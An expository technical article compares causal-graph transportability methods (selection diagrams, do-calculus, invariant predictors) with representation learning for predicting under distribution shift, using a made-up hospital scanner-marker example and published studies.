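# Causal graphs and representation learning: provable extrapolation versus reasoning about images and text

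## Prediction when conditions change

A predictive model uses a record, such as a chest X-ray, to guess something nobody has checked yet, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers fit the model to old records whose answers they know, then apply it to new ones. Most of the theory assumes that old and new records are independent draws from one probability distribution. This assumption often fails because hospitals, countries and years differ, so a model that does very well in one hospital can do badly in another.

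Two bodies of research address this problem. Causal-graph methods use a diagram of what causes what to derive which knowledge carries over to a new setting. They provide proofs, but they need named and measured variables and a diagram that researchers trust. Representation learning trains a network to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers useful for prediction. It works on raw data, but usually without proof that the numbers will stay useful in a new setting.

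### Environments, mechanisms and graphs

An *environment*, or *domain*, is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as one hospital. A model learns from data in the *source* environment and has to predict in the *target* environment. A *distribution shift* is a difference between their probability distributions.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses weather stations to explain the causal view of such shifts. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. But the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both countries, because the same physics applies. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature lacks this stability, because it depends on how many high stations each country has.

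A *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no cycles. A *structural causal model* adds the details. It produces every variable Xᵢ by an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, fᵢ for a function and Uᵢ for a noise term that covers whatever the graph leaves out. The noise terms must be independent of one another; if two of them move together, the graph lacks a common cause. The function, or the conditional distribution P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ) that it and the noise produce, is the *mechanism* of Xᵢ. Multiplying all the mechanisms gives the joint distribution of the variables.

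An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms from outside. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces a mechanism with a constant, while a soft one changes the function or the noise and lets the variable keep varying. Stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. Data on these two quantities alone cannot show whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks or economic development drives both, because all three graphs can produce the same data. The direction of the arrows has to come from further assumptions, an experiment, data from several environments or an expert.

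Schölkopf and colleagues treat every distribution shift as a change in at least one mechanism. They also conjecture that small shifts usually change only a few mechanisms. Testing this conjecture requires data from more than one environment.

### A disease, a texture and a scanner marker

The discussion from here on uses a made-up example. Half of all patients have a disease (Y = 1 if sick, Y = 0 if healthy). Lung texture T agrees with Y in 80% of both sick and healthy patients in every hospital. A scanner marker M, such as the imprint of a particular machine, agrees with Y in 90% of cases in hospital A, where staff send most sick patients to that machine. In hospital B the routine is reversed, so M agrees with Y in only 10% of cases. T and M are independent given Y.

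The graph has two arrows, Y → T and Y → M, and the joint distribution is P(Y) · P(T | Y) · P(M | Y). Only P(M | Y) differs between the hospitals. The numbers per 1,000 patients are as follows.

| T | M | A: sick | A: healthy | B: sick | B: healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 360 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 360 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 90 | 40 |

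The best predictor in A always matches M, even in the two rows where T and M disagree. For a patient in A with T = 0 and M = 1, the odds of disease are (0.2 × 0.9) to (0.8 × 0.1), or 2.25 to 1, so the best guess is "sick". With T = 1 and M = 0, the odds are 2.25 to 1 for "healthy". This predictor is right for 90% of patients in A and 10% in B, while a rule that follows T alone is right for 80% in both.

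Giving up M costs ten points in A. Nothing in A's records suggests that the price is worth paying.

### Identifiability, consistency and error in a new environment

Papers on this subject offer at least three different promises under the name of a guarantee.

*Identifiability* is about what unlimited data could determine. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) quotes Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's definition: a quantity Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two causal models S₁ and S₂ that satisfy them, P(S₁) = P(S₂) implies Q(S₁) = Q(S₂). In other words, models that agree on all the data must agree on Q. If the only data are hospital A's records, the probability of disease given T and M is identifiable for A but not for hospital B, because A's records are compatible with any behaviour of M in B.

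A procedure is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows. Schölkopf and colleagues note that strong results of this kind exist for independent draws from one distribution. Nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and neural networks can converge to the lowest achievable error on that distribution. In hospital A the procedure converges to "follow M", and a larger sample from A only makes the developers more confident in that rule.

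Identifiability does not guarantee a usable estimate either. Maclaren and Nicholson prove that an identifiable quantity always has an estimator that returns the right value when given the exact distribution of the data. But that estimator may be discontinuous, so a tiny error in the distribution can make the answer very wrong, and real samples always contain some error. Stability requires restricting the functions that the causal model may contain, which the graph alone does not do.

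A hospital buying the software would want a *bound on error in a new environment*. "Follow T" has such a bound because its error is 20% in every hospital where the mechanism of T is the same, regardless of how M changes or how common the disease is. The bound holds even though the probability of disease given T and M in the new hospital remains unidentified. A method can therefore offer a useful bound without identifiability, and consistency does not guarantee one.

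### Four kinds of extrapolation

"Extrapolation" has a similar problem, since it covers at least four situations that call for different assumptions.

Hospital B has a *changed mechanism*. Every combination of T and M that occurs in B also occurs in A, and only the link between disease and marker differs.

In an *unseen intervention*, somebody acts on a known variable in a way that never appears in the training data. Suppose hospital A scraps its other machines, so that every patient gets M = 1, written do(M = 1). The rule "follow M" now classifies everyone as sick and is right half the time, while "follow T" is still right 80% of the time. Formally, an intervention is also a changed mechanism, but the hospital knows which mechanism it replaced and with what, whereas the developers looking at B may know neither.

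*Unseen values* lie outside the range of the training data. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can fit sums of five-digit numbers perfectly and fail on six-digit ones. The usual protection is *overlap*, the condition that every case in the target has positive probability in the source. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) explicitly assumes a version of overlap in which the training domains jointly cover all values of the causal factors. It cites a proof by Ahuja and colleagues that generalisation is impossible without such overlap, even in a simple linear setting.

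*Unseen combinations* are familiar parts in a new arrangement. Schölkopf and colleagues point to vision systems that recognise an object with high accuracy except in settings where the training images rarely showed it. Overlap then holds for the object and the setting separately, but fails or nearly fails for the pair.

Overlap gets harder to satisfy as records include more variables. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows this for comparisons of treated and untreated patients, where knowing more patient characteristics makes it possible to predict more accurately who received the treatment. The same reasoning applies to source and target. Overlap is also not enough by itself, as hospital B shows.

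### Why source and target need a link

If the developers obtain T and M for patients in hospital B but no diagnoses, they will notice that something has changed, because T and M disagree for 740 patients in 1,000 there, against 260 in A. But they cannot tell what changed. M may have reversed while T stayed the same, as in the table, or T may have reversed while M stayed the same. The second case would swap the "sick" and "healthy" columns for B but leave the counts of T and M unchanged. Any rule that is right for a share p of patients in one case is right for 1 − p in the other, so no rule can be right for more than 50% of patients in both. Ruling out the second case requires an assumption, here that the disease marks lung tissue in the same way everywhere.

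In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved general results from pairs of this sort. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. They examined three popular assumptions. The first, *covariate shift*, is that the probability of each label given the input is the same in source and target. The second is that the unlabelled inputs of the two are similar, by a distance measure suited to the class of rules considered. The third is that some single rule in the class does well in both.

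One construction places source points at odd positions on a line and target points at even positions. The source labels are all 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Simple cut-off rules can hardly distinguish the two sets of points, so the inputs count as close. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point belongs to both sets. The learner receives the same data whichever target labelling is true, and its errors under the two labellings add up to 1. So for every learner and every sample size, there is a target on which the error is at least one half with probability at least one half. A second theorem gives the same result when covariate shift holds and some rule does well on both source and target.

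Ben-David and colleagues remark that the same phenomena occur even when the source formally overlaps with the target, because the source can give the target's points so little weight that no realistic sample contains them. They also find that a common remedy, reweighting the source examples to resemble the target's inputs, is unreliable. In two nearly identical set-ups, reweighting drives the target error towards 0 in one and towards 1 in the other.

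A rule's error changes little between source and target if the inputs are similar and some single rule predicts well in both. An earlier theorem bounds the change in any rule's error by λ + d, where λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that one rule can reach and d is the distance between the source and target inputs. For hospitals A and B, with all rules on T and M allowed, λ is 0.4 and d is 0.96. The bound is therefore 1.36, which is no help because an error rate can't change by more than 1. Computing λ also requires diagnoses from the target, which the developers don't have.

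Yang and colleagues extend the negative result to noise-free data and very small classes of rules. Their learner sees correct labels on a finite region of an infinite set of inputs and must then label all the rest correctly. If the order in which inputs appear is fixed in advance, say by length, some finite amount of training is enough for any finite class. If the amount of training must be fixed without knowing the order, no class of more than two rules has a guarantee. Among three yes-or-no rules, two must agree on infinitely many inputs, and if enough of those inputs come first, the learner cannot tell the two rules apart by the end of training. Requiring exact correctness everywhere is severe, but they argue that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. On their account, a guarantee depends on both the class of rules and the particular split between training and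 test.

Positive results instead restrict the possible domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) relates the number of training domains needed for low error across a family of domains to one measure of complexity, with upper and lower bounds that nearly match. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that its methods cannot learn when domains are unrestricted, but can learn linear rules when each domain's data follow a normal distribution within each class. The number of domains required then grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. Both papers treat the training domains as a random sample from a population of domains. They therefore still assume a link between source and target, since a new hospital, for example, must come from the same population as the training hospitals.

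### When the record is a scan

In practice, a radiologist's computer receives a scan rather than the values of T and M. The scan is a grid of pixels that depend jointly on T, M and many other factors.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example of M in 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The networks correctly identified the source of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in more than 99.9% of cases. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the source of an image strongly predicted the diagnosis. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random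 case with pneumonia above a random case without it.

The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of its home hospitals, where it scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, so that score was a badly inflated estimate of how well the network detects pneumonia. When the researchers resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the gap to Indiana disappeared.

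A network can almost always identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, so the two sets of images hardly overlap in pixel space, even when the patients and their lungs are much alike.

The problem persists in larger models. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten networks pretrained on tissue images. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre, which was easier to predict from their output than the type of cancer. Mistakes about cancer type tended to come from confusion with images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust and corrections for staining and centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

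The output of such a network is a *representation*. *Representation Learning* (Wang, 2025) describes it as a map from a high-dimensional data point, such as the 784 pixels of a small digit image, to a much shorter list of numbers that keeps the essential features. Wang names two common defects. The list may contain features that merely accompany the label, such as grass in pictures of dogs, and a single number may mix several features, so that no entry corresponds to T or M alone.

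If T and M are columns in a table, and a graph marks M's mechanism as the one that differs between hospitals, a short argument shows how to get 80% accuracy in every hospital. Transport formulas generalise this argument. It can't be applied to pixels alone, because nobody has specified which function of the pixels is T. A network trained on scans from hospital A can still reach up to 90% accuracy there if the scans show M clearly, but nothing in the training data favours using T over M. Causal representation learning tries to recover T and M from the scans, which requires further assumptions.

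## How a causal graph gives predictions for a new environment

From 2011 onwards, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general method, called *transportability*, for calculating from a causal graph what carries over to a new environment. They usually consider researchers who have run a randomised trial in one population and want to know the treatment's effect in another, where they can only observe. The method also covers prediction without intervention, such as diagnosis.

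### Selection nodes

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) start from a causal graph that the source and target environments share. They turn it into a *selection diagram* by adding *selection nodes*, written S, with arrows into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two environments. Moving from source to target then means changing the value of S to s*, so the target distribution P*(y) equals P(y | s*).

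Each absent arrow is an assumption. Leaving T without a selection node means assuming that the same function and the same noise produce T in both hospitals. Adding a node is always safe but gives up information. If every variable has a node, nothing carries over from the source, and researchers have to study the target from scratch. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that deciding where the nodes belong takes more knowledge than drawing a graph of one population. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) points out that no amount of source data can show whether a relation also holds in the target.

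The next step is to read independences off the diagram, using a criterion called *d-separation*. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path if the path passes through a member of the set that has an arrow leaving it along the path. The set also blocks a path if two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, called a *collider*, and neither the collider nor any variable downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

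For hospitals A and B, the diagram is Y → T and Y → M, with S → M. The only path from S to Y is S → M ← Y, which has a collider at M. Conditioning on T alone leaves this path blocked, so P*(Y | T) = P(Y | T), and what the developers learned about texture in A holds in B. Conditioning on M as well opens the path, so once a doctor knows the marker, knowing the hospital changes the odds of disease. Developers who have data only from A should therefore use T and ignore M.

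### The three rules of do-calculus

Questions about treatments also involve the do-operator. *Do-calculus*, which Pearl published in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain this operator. X, Y, Z and W stand for separate sets of variables, and lowercase letters stand for their values.

1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deleting all arrows into X. The deletion reflects the intervention, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
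2. **Replacing an action by an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z. Without its outgoing arrows, Z can only be linked to Y by a route that doesn't run through Z's effects, such as a common cause. If no such link remains, seeing Z = z is as informative as setting it.
3. **Dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. In this case acting on Z makes no difference to Y.

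### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is about applying the result of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. Age Z affects both the outcome Y and the treatment X that people would choose for themselves. A selection node points to Z because the age distribution differs between the two cities.

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

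= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The second line follows from the ordinary rules of probability. In the third line, rule 1 removes s* from the first factor, because age and treatment together separate the outcome from the selection node. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor, because treatment does not change anyone's age. The trial provides the first factor, and a census of New York provides the second.

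In a made-up example, 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones recover under treatment. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, 71% recover there. If 40% of people in New York are young, the formula gives a recovery rate of 62% there.

Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for a century. The derivation adds the condition under which reweighting is correct. As a second example, suppose Z is language skill, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor outcome, and that age was not recorded. Skill levels differ between the cities. If this is only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, and the age distributions are equal, the right answer for New York is the unadjusted 71%, and reweighting by skill can introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted figure is wrong. The recorded distributions can be identical in the two cases, so deciding whether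 to use the unadjusted figure requires knowing why skill levels differ.

In a third example the variable lies between treatment and outcome. A drug X changes a biomarker Z, both affect a disease Y, and hidden factors influence who takes the drug as well as who falls ill. The biomarker responds differently in the new population, so the selection node points to Z. The formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x).

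The weights are now the frequencies of each biomarker level among people in the target who take the drug. Rule 2 permits this, provided no hidden factor affects both X and Z. A cheap observational study of the biomarker then replaces a second long trial. Formulas for larger diagrams can also save work by showing which variables researchers don't need to measure.

### What completeness means

A derivation succeeds once S appears only in terms without a do-operator. Researchers can estimate those terms by observing the target, and the remaining terms from the source. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) cites Bareinboim and Pearl's proof that this criterion is both sufficient and necessary for causal effects. The necessity, called *completeness*, means that if no sequence of the three rules leads to such an expression, no formula exists without additional assumptions.

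Someone who fails to find a derivation can't tell whether none exists or it is just long. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that settles the question. Proving the procedure complete required showing that transport is impossible whenever the procedure fails. The way to show this is to find two models that fit the same diagram and produce the same data in both populations but give different answers. If T and M both have selection nodes, the reversed marker and the reversed texture in hospital B are such a pair.

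Some treatment effects cannot be computed for a new environment. In a simple example, there is a selection node on the outcome Y, and X and Y have a hidden common cause. The trial measures the effect under the old mechanism, while the target's records mix the new effect with the influence of the hidden cause. No formula can recover the new effect from these data, although they may still confine it to a range. Without the hidden cause, P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x), so the target's records are enough and the trial is unnecessary.

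Completeness holds for a given diagram when the functions relating its variables can take any form. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis. Further assumptions, such as that effects are monotonic or that variables do not interact, can permit transport where the diagram alone does not. If the diagram is wrong, the formula derived from it will also be wrong, even if the rules are applied correctly.

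### When the disease is rarer

Suppose a third hospital, C, has the same lung mechanism but only 10% of its patients are sick. Y now needs a selection node too, and P(Y | T) no longer carries over. P(T | Y) still does, and Bayes' rule combines it with the new prevalence:

P*(Y = 1 | T = 1) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

In hospital A the same texture meant an 80% chance of disease. "Follow T" is still right for 80% of patients in C, as its error bound guarantees. But at 31% "healthy" is the better guess even for patients with the suspicious texture, and calling everybody healthy is right for 90%. (A hospital that cares more about missed cases than false alarms would of course not do this.)

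The developers can work out the 10% without any diagnoses from C. If a share π of patients is sick, the texture appears in a share 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) of all patients. If they find it in 26% of patients, then π = 10%.

The same idea improves on "use T only" in hospital B, once unlabelled records from B are available. Let a be the share of sick patients in B with M = 1, and b the share among the healthy. Half of all patients are sick, so the proportions with T = 1, M = 1 and with T = 0, M = 1 must satisfy

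0.4a + 0.1b = 0.13 and 0.1a + 0.4b = 0.37.

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which shows the developers that the marker has reversed. They read it backwards and are right for 90% of patients without having seen any diagnoses from B. Besides the diagram, this requires that T be more common among the sick than among the healthy. It also depends entirely on there being no selection node at T. If the texture had reversed instead of the marker, the resulting rule would be wrong for 90% of patients.

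### From a formula to an estimate, and the overlap limit

A transport formula expresses an unknown quantity in terms of distributions that researchers can sample. They predict the quantity by replacing each distribution with an estimate. If every estimate converges to its true value and the formula is continuous there, the prediction converges too. With a finite number of age groups, the New York formula consists of sums and products, so it is continuous. Identification and consistent estimation together therefore give a consistent prediction for New York, even if no patients there have been treated.

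This argument requires overlap, meaning that every value of z in the target must also occur among the trial's participants, because the trial provides P(y | do(x), z) only for those values. Suppose the trial excluded people over 80, and that they make up 15% of New Yorkers. Enlarging the trial under the same entry rule would not help. Recovery in the excluded group could still be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall recovery rate could lie anywhere in a range 15 percentage points wide.

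The selection diagram for this case is correct. People over 80 respond alike in both cities, but nobody has observed how they respond in either. The mechanism of Y is a function of age and treatment, and the diagram does not specify its shape. Two functions that agree up to age 80 and differ afterwards are compatible with the same graph and produce the same trial data. A graph that justifies applying a distribution observed in one environment to another therefore still doesn't determine a function's values outside the observed range.

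Extending the curve requires an assumption about its shape. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) consider only linear relations and note that this avoids the problem of overlap. A line fitted to patients aged 20 to 80 gives a value for age 90, but whether the relation is still linear at 90 can't be tested with data from younger patients.

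### The best predictor for the worst case

So far the goal has been to predict for one known target. Developers often don't know where their software will end up and want a rule that can't go badly wrong anywhere. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a theorem for this situation, under three conditions:

- Some set of features is *invariant*, meaning that the distribution of Y given these features is the same in all training environments.
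- The same holds in the target.
- Y is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and the noise is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere.

The proposed rule regresses Y on only the invariant features. No linear predictor has a smaller worst-case expected squared error over all targets that satisfy the second condition. A nonlinear version of this result has also been proved.

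Under these conditions, the rule's error equals the variance of the noise, whatever else happens in the target environment. Any predictor that uses additional features has a worst-case error at least as high, because those features could be random numbers unrelated to Y in the target, and no predictor's error can be below the noise variance there.

Only the first condition can be checked on training data, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anything nontrivial can be proved without an assumption like the second. The argument also assumes that the target with random features could actually occur. If the other features never change that much, a rule that uses them may do better in the worst case than one that ignores them.

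*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes the version of the theorem for direct causes. If the features include all direct causes of Y, and new environments arise from arbitrary interventions on the features but never on Y, then predicting Y from its direct causes is worst-case optimal. This can fail when Y and a feature share a hidden cause, because the recorded causes then do not capture the whole mechanism that determines Y.

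The direct causes of Y are one of several invariant feature sets, and they often predict poorly. In the hospital example, the hospitals recorded no causes of the disease, so a predictor restricted to causes would have no features and would be right half the time. The texture, an effect of the disease, gives 80% accuracy in both A and B. Kostin and colleagues give a general procedure for cases without hidden common causes. Starting from all features, the developers remove every direct effect of Y whose mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of it. For hospitals A and B, this means removing M and keeping T. The predictor that uses all the remaining features has the lowest target error of any invariant predictor. With hidden common causes, there may be no single best set, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of features.

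A rule with the best worst-case guarantee also need not have the lowest average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which Y affects one extra feature, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the strength averages zero, the invariant rule has a lower average error in new environments than ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, the invariant rule has the lower error only when the strength varies enough.

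### A test on sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether this promise holds in practice on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has several domains. For example, the models for income were trained on other parts of the United States and tested on New England. For voting, the unseen domain was the South, and for unemployment it was people without a high school diploma.

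The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. *Causal* features almost certainly influence the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them. *Arguably causal* features include all the causal features, plus any that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the outcome. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking count as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal.

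| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none listed |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none listed |

They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and chose among them by accuracy within the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models using all features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within error bars, and the models using arguably causal features beat those using causal features. In 7 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer.

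Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from training domains to new domains with all features than with only causal ones. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, because the model using them always predicted the more common answer. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

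The sorting of features surely contains mistakes, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. They repeated the comparison after removing single features from the causal set and adding single features to the arguably causal set, and they also tried 500 random subsets per task. None of these clearly beat the full set of features, except for a few subsets in one task, which was about students' answers in an online learning program. All the random subsets that beat the full set lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

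### Why the theorem survives

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. This is the right reading, since the theorem compares worst cases over a large family of targets, while the study measures accuracy in particular ones.

The first of two possible explanations is that the worst case is rare. Suppose the marker agrees with the disease in 85% to 95% of patients in every existing hospital. "Follow T" is still the safest rule against arbitrary changes, but it performs worse than "follow M" in all of them.

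The second is that the theorem's conditions fail. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue for this in a direct reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they examined how far each feature's relation to the outcome shifts between domains. The relation shifted most for many features on the causal lists, including race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly at all for many non-causal features. They infer that either the causal labels are wrong or there are unrecorded common causes. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a cause's relation to the outcome can also shift when another cause becomes more common, even if the mechanism stays the same.

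Their reply includes a small simulation with y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. Using all features predicts better if s is still 1 in the test data, but using x alone predicts better if s is −1. If the features are independent and the training sample is large, the two approaches do equally well at s = ½, because dropping r adds an error proportional to s² and keeping it adds one proportional to (1 − s)². Dropping r therefore helps only if the relation between r and y loses more than half its strength. However, the equation generates y from r as well as from x, which makes r a cause with an unstable effect. The simulation therefore supports dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

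We cannot tell from the accuracies alone how much each explanation contributes. Mild shifts are enough to explain why models using all features did better. The larger drops for causal features in 7 tasks fit better with failed conditions, although some of these drops may reflect a change in how common each answer is, which directly affects the accuracy of any model that always gives the same answer. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would not expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A selection diagram represents such a difference with a selection node pointing to the outcome, and the theorem then no longer applies.

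They also suggest that ordinary training does so well because the domains may be reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier in one is the best in all. That conclusion holds if the weights depend only on the features. Hospitals A and B are also reweightings of each other, since every combination of T, M and Y occurs in both, but there the weights depend on the diagnosis as well, and the best rules for the two hospitals are opposite.

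Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant predictors tend to do worse than other predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available source data usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and a predictor restricted to invariant features may be weak in the target environment. They propose collecting a few labelled cases from the target and using them to choose between candidate predictors trained on the source. For linear regression, they prove that the number of labelled target cases needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others, provided there is enough source data and the shift in the features is limited. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably take advantage of the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. Causal knowledge helps most when mechanisms have shifted a lot, because large shifts produce large gaps.

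In hospital B, where "follow T" is right for 80% of patients and "follow M" for 10%, ten diagnoses are almost always enough to tell which rule is better. If the accuracy of "follow M" had fallen only from 90% to 78%, separating the two rules by two standard errors by counting their errors would take more than 3,000 diagnoses, but choosing the wrong rule would lower accuracy by two percentage points.

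## Why causal graphs struggle with images and text

Someone who has only a folder of scans or doctors' letters has neither the variables nor the graph that a transport formula needs.

### The variables are missing

Pixels make poor variables for a causal graph. A given pixel of a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, and if a patient stands two centimetres further left, everything moves to other pixels. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because the same tissue determines both, not because one affects the other, so a graph over pixels would need hidden common causes almost everywhere. Word positions are no better. "Pneumonia" is the first word of "pneumonia in the left lung" but the fourth word of "no sign of pneumonia in the left lung", which means the opposite.

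*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) describes causal variables as the ones that interventions act on. For a medical scan, these could include the condition of the patient's lung, which a doctor can treat, and the type of scanner, which a hospital can replace. Someone can also edit a pixel in the scan, but that doesn't change the patient's illness.

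The other option is to treat the whole scan as one variable X, with the graph Y → X. The hospitals use their scanners differently, so the mechanism of X differs between them, which requires a selection node, S → X. P*(x | y), the way disease looks on scans in hospital B, is then unknown. P*(y | x) doesn't carry over from hospital A either, because the arrows from S and Y meet at X, and conditioning on X opens the path between them.

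Some scans show the suspicious texture but no marker (T = 1, M = 0). In hospital A, 40 of the 130 patients with such scans (31%) are sick. In hospital B, 360 of 370 (97%) are sick. If the texture had reversed in B instead of the marker, 10 of 370 (3%) would be sick. The one-node diagram allows both versions of B, since each only changes the mechanism of X. As with T and M in a table, both versions produce the same unlabelled records, so no formula can give the right answer in both.

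If T and M are separate nodes, leaving out the arrow from S to T rules out the reversed texture. The developers can't express that assumption in the one-node diagram, where they can only mark the whole scan as changed or unchanged, so they can't specify that the marker changed but the lungs did not.

The argument depends on the direction of the arrow between X and Y. If Y is the verdict of a radiologist who looked only at the scan, the graph is X → Y. As long as radiologists in both hospitals read scans alike, P(y | x) carries over even though the scans differ. The same holds when Y is a reader's rating of a film review as positive or negative. But the developers are then predicting the radiologist's verdict, which may not match the patient's actual condition. They also still need overlap between the two sets of scans.

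### Many graphs fit the same records

Even if somebody has extracted T and M from the scans, the developers still need the graph. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to learn it from data.

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual test, which is that the graphs must have the same links, ignoring arrowheads, and the same colliders among triples whose outer two variables have no link. In the hospital graph T ← Y → M, texture and marker are dependent, but independent given the disease. The same is true in T → Y → M and M → Y → T. Only T → Y ← M differs, because there T and M are independent but become dependent given Y.

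Equivalent graphs can lead to opposite advice. Put the selection node at M. Under the true graph, T ← Y → M, the developers should use T alone. Under M → Y → T, conditioning on M blocks the only path from S to Y, so P(Y | T, M) would carry over and "follow M" would be the right rule. Hospital A's records fit both graphs equally well. (Unlabelled records from B would expose this particular mistake. Under the wrong graph T and M should still disagree for 260 patients in 1,000, not 740.)

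*Constraint-based* discovery works from independence tests. The best-known method, the PC algorithm, has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. For each linked pair, look for a set of other variables that makes the two independent. If there is one, delete the link and remember the set.
3. Wherever i and j each have a link to k but not to each other, make k a collider unless k was in the set that separated them.
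4. Orient any remaining link if one of its two directions would create a new collider or a cycle.

On hospital A's records, step 2 deletes the link between T and M because they are independent given Y. Step 3 adds no arrowheads because Y was in the separating set, so step 4 has none from which to orient the remaining links. The output, T – Y – M without arrowheads, is the correct equivalence class, and no method that uses only independences can narrow it further.

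*Score-based* discovery gives each graph a score, such as its fit to the data minus a penalty for every arrow, and looks for the graph with the best score. There are 25 possible graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need more than 130 years to score all the graphs for ten variables. Cleverer searches avoid listing every graph, but the problem is NP-hard (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021, *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*), which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, such as greedy search, which changes one arrow at a time. NOTEARS, another popular and newer method, treats the strengths of all possible arrows as continuous numbers and minimises the prediction error under a constraint that rules out cycles. With a finite sample,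 neither method is certain to find the best graph.

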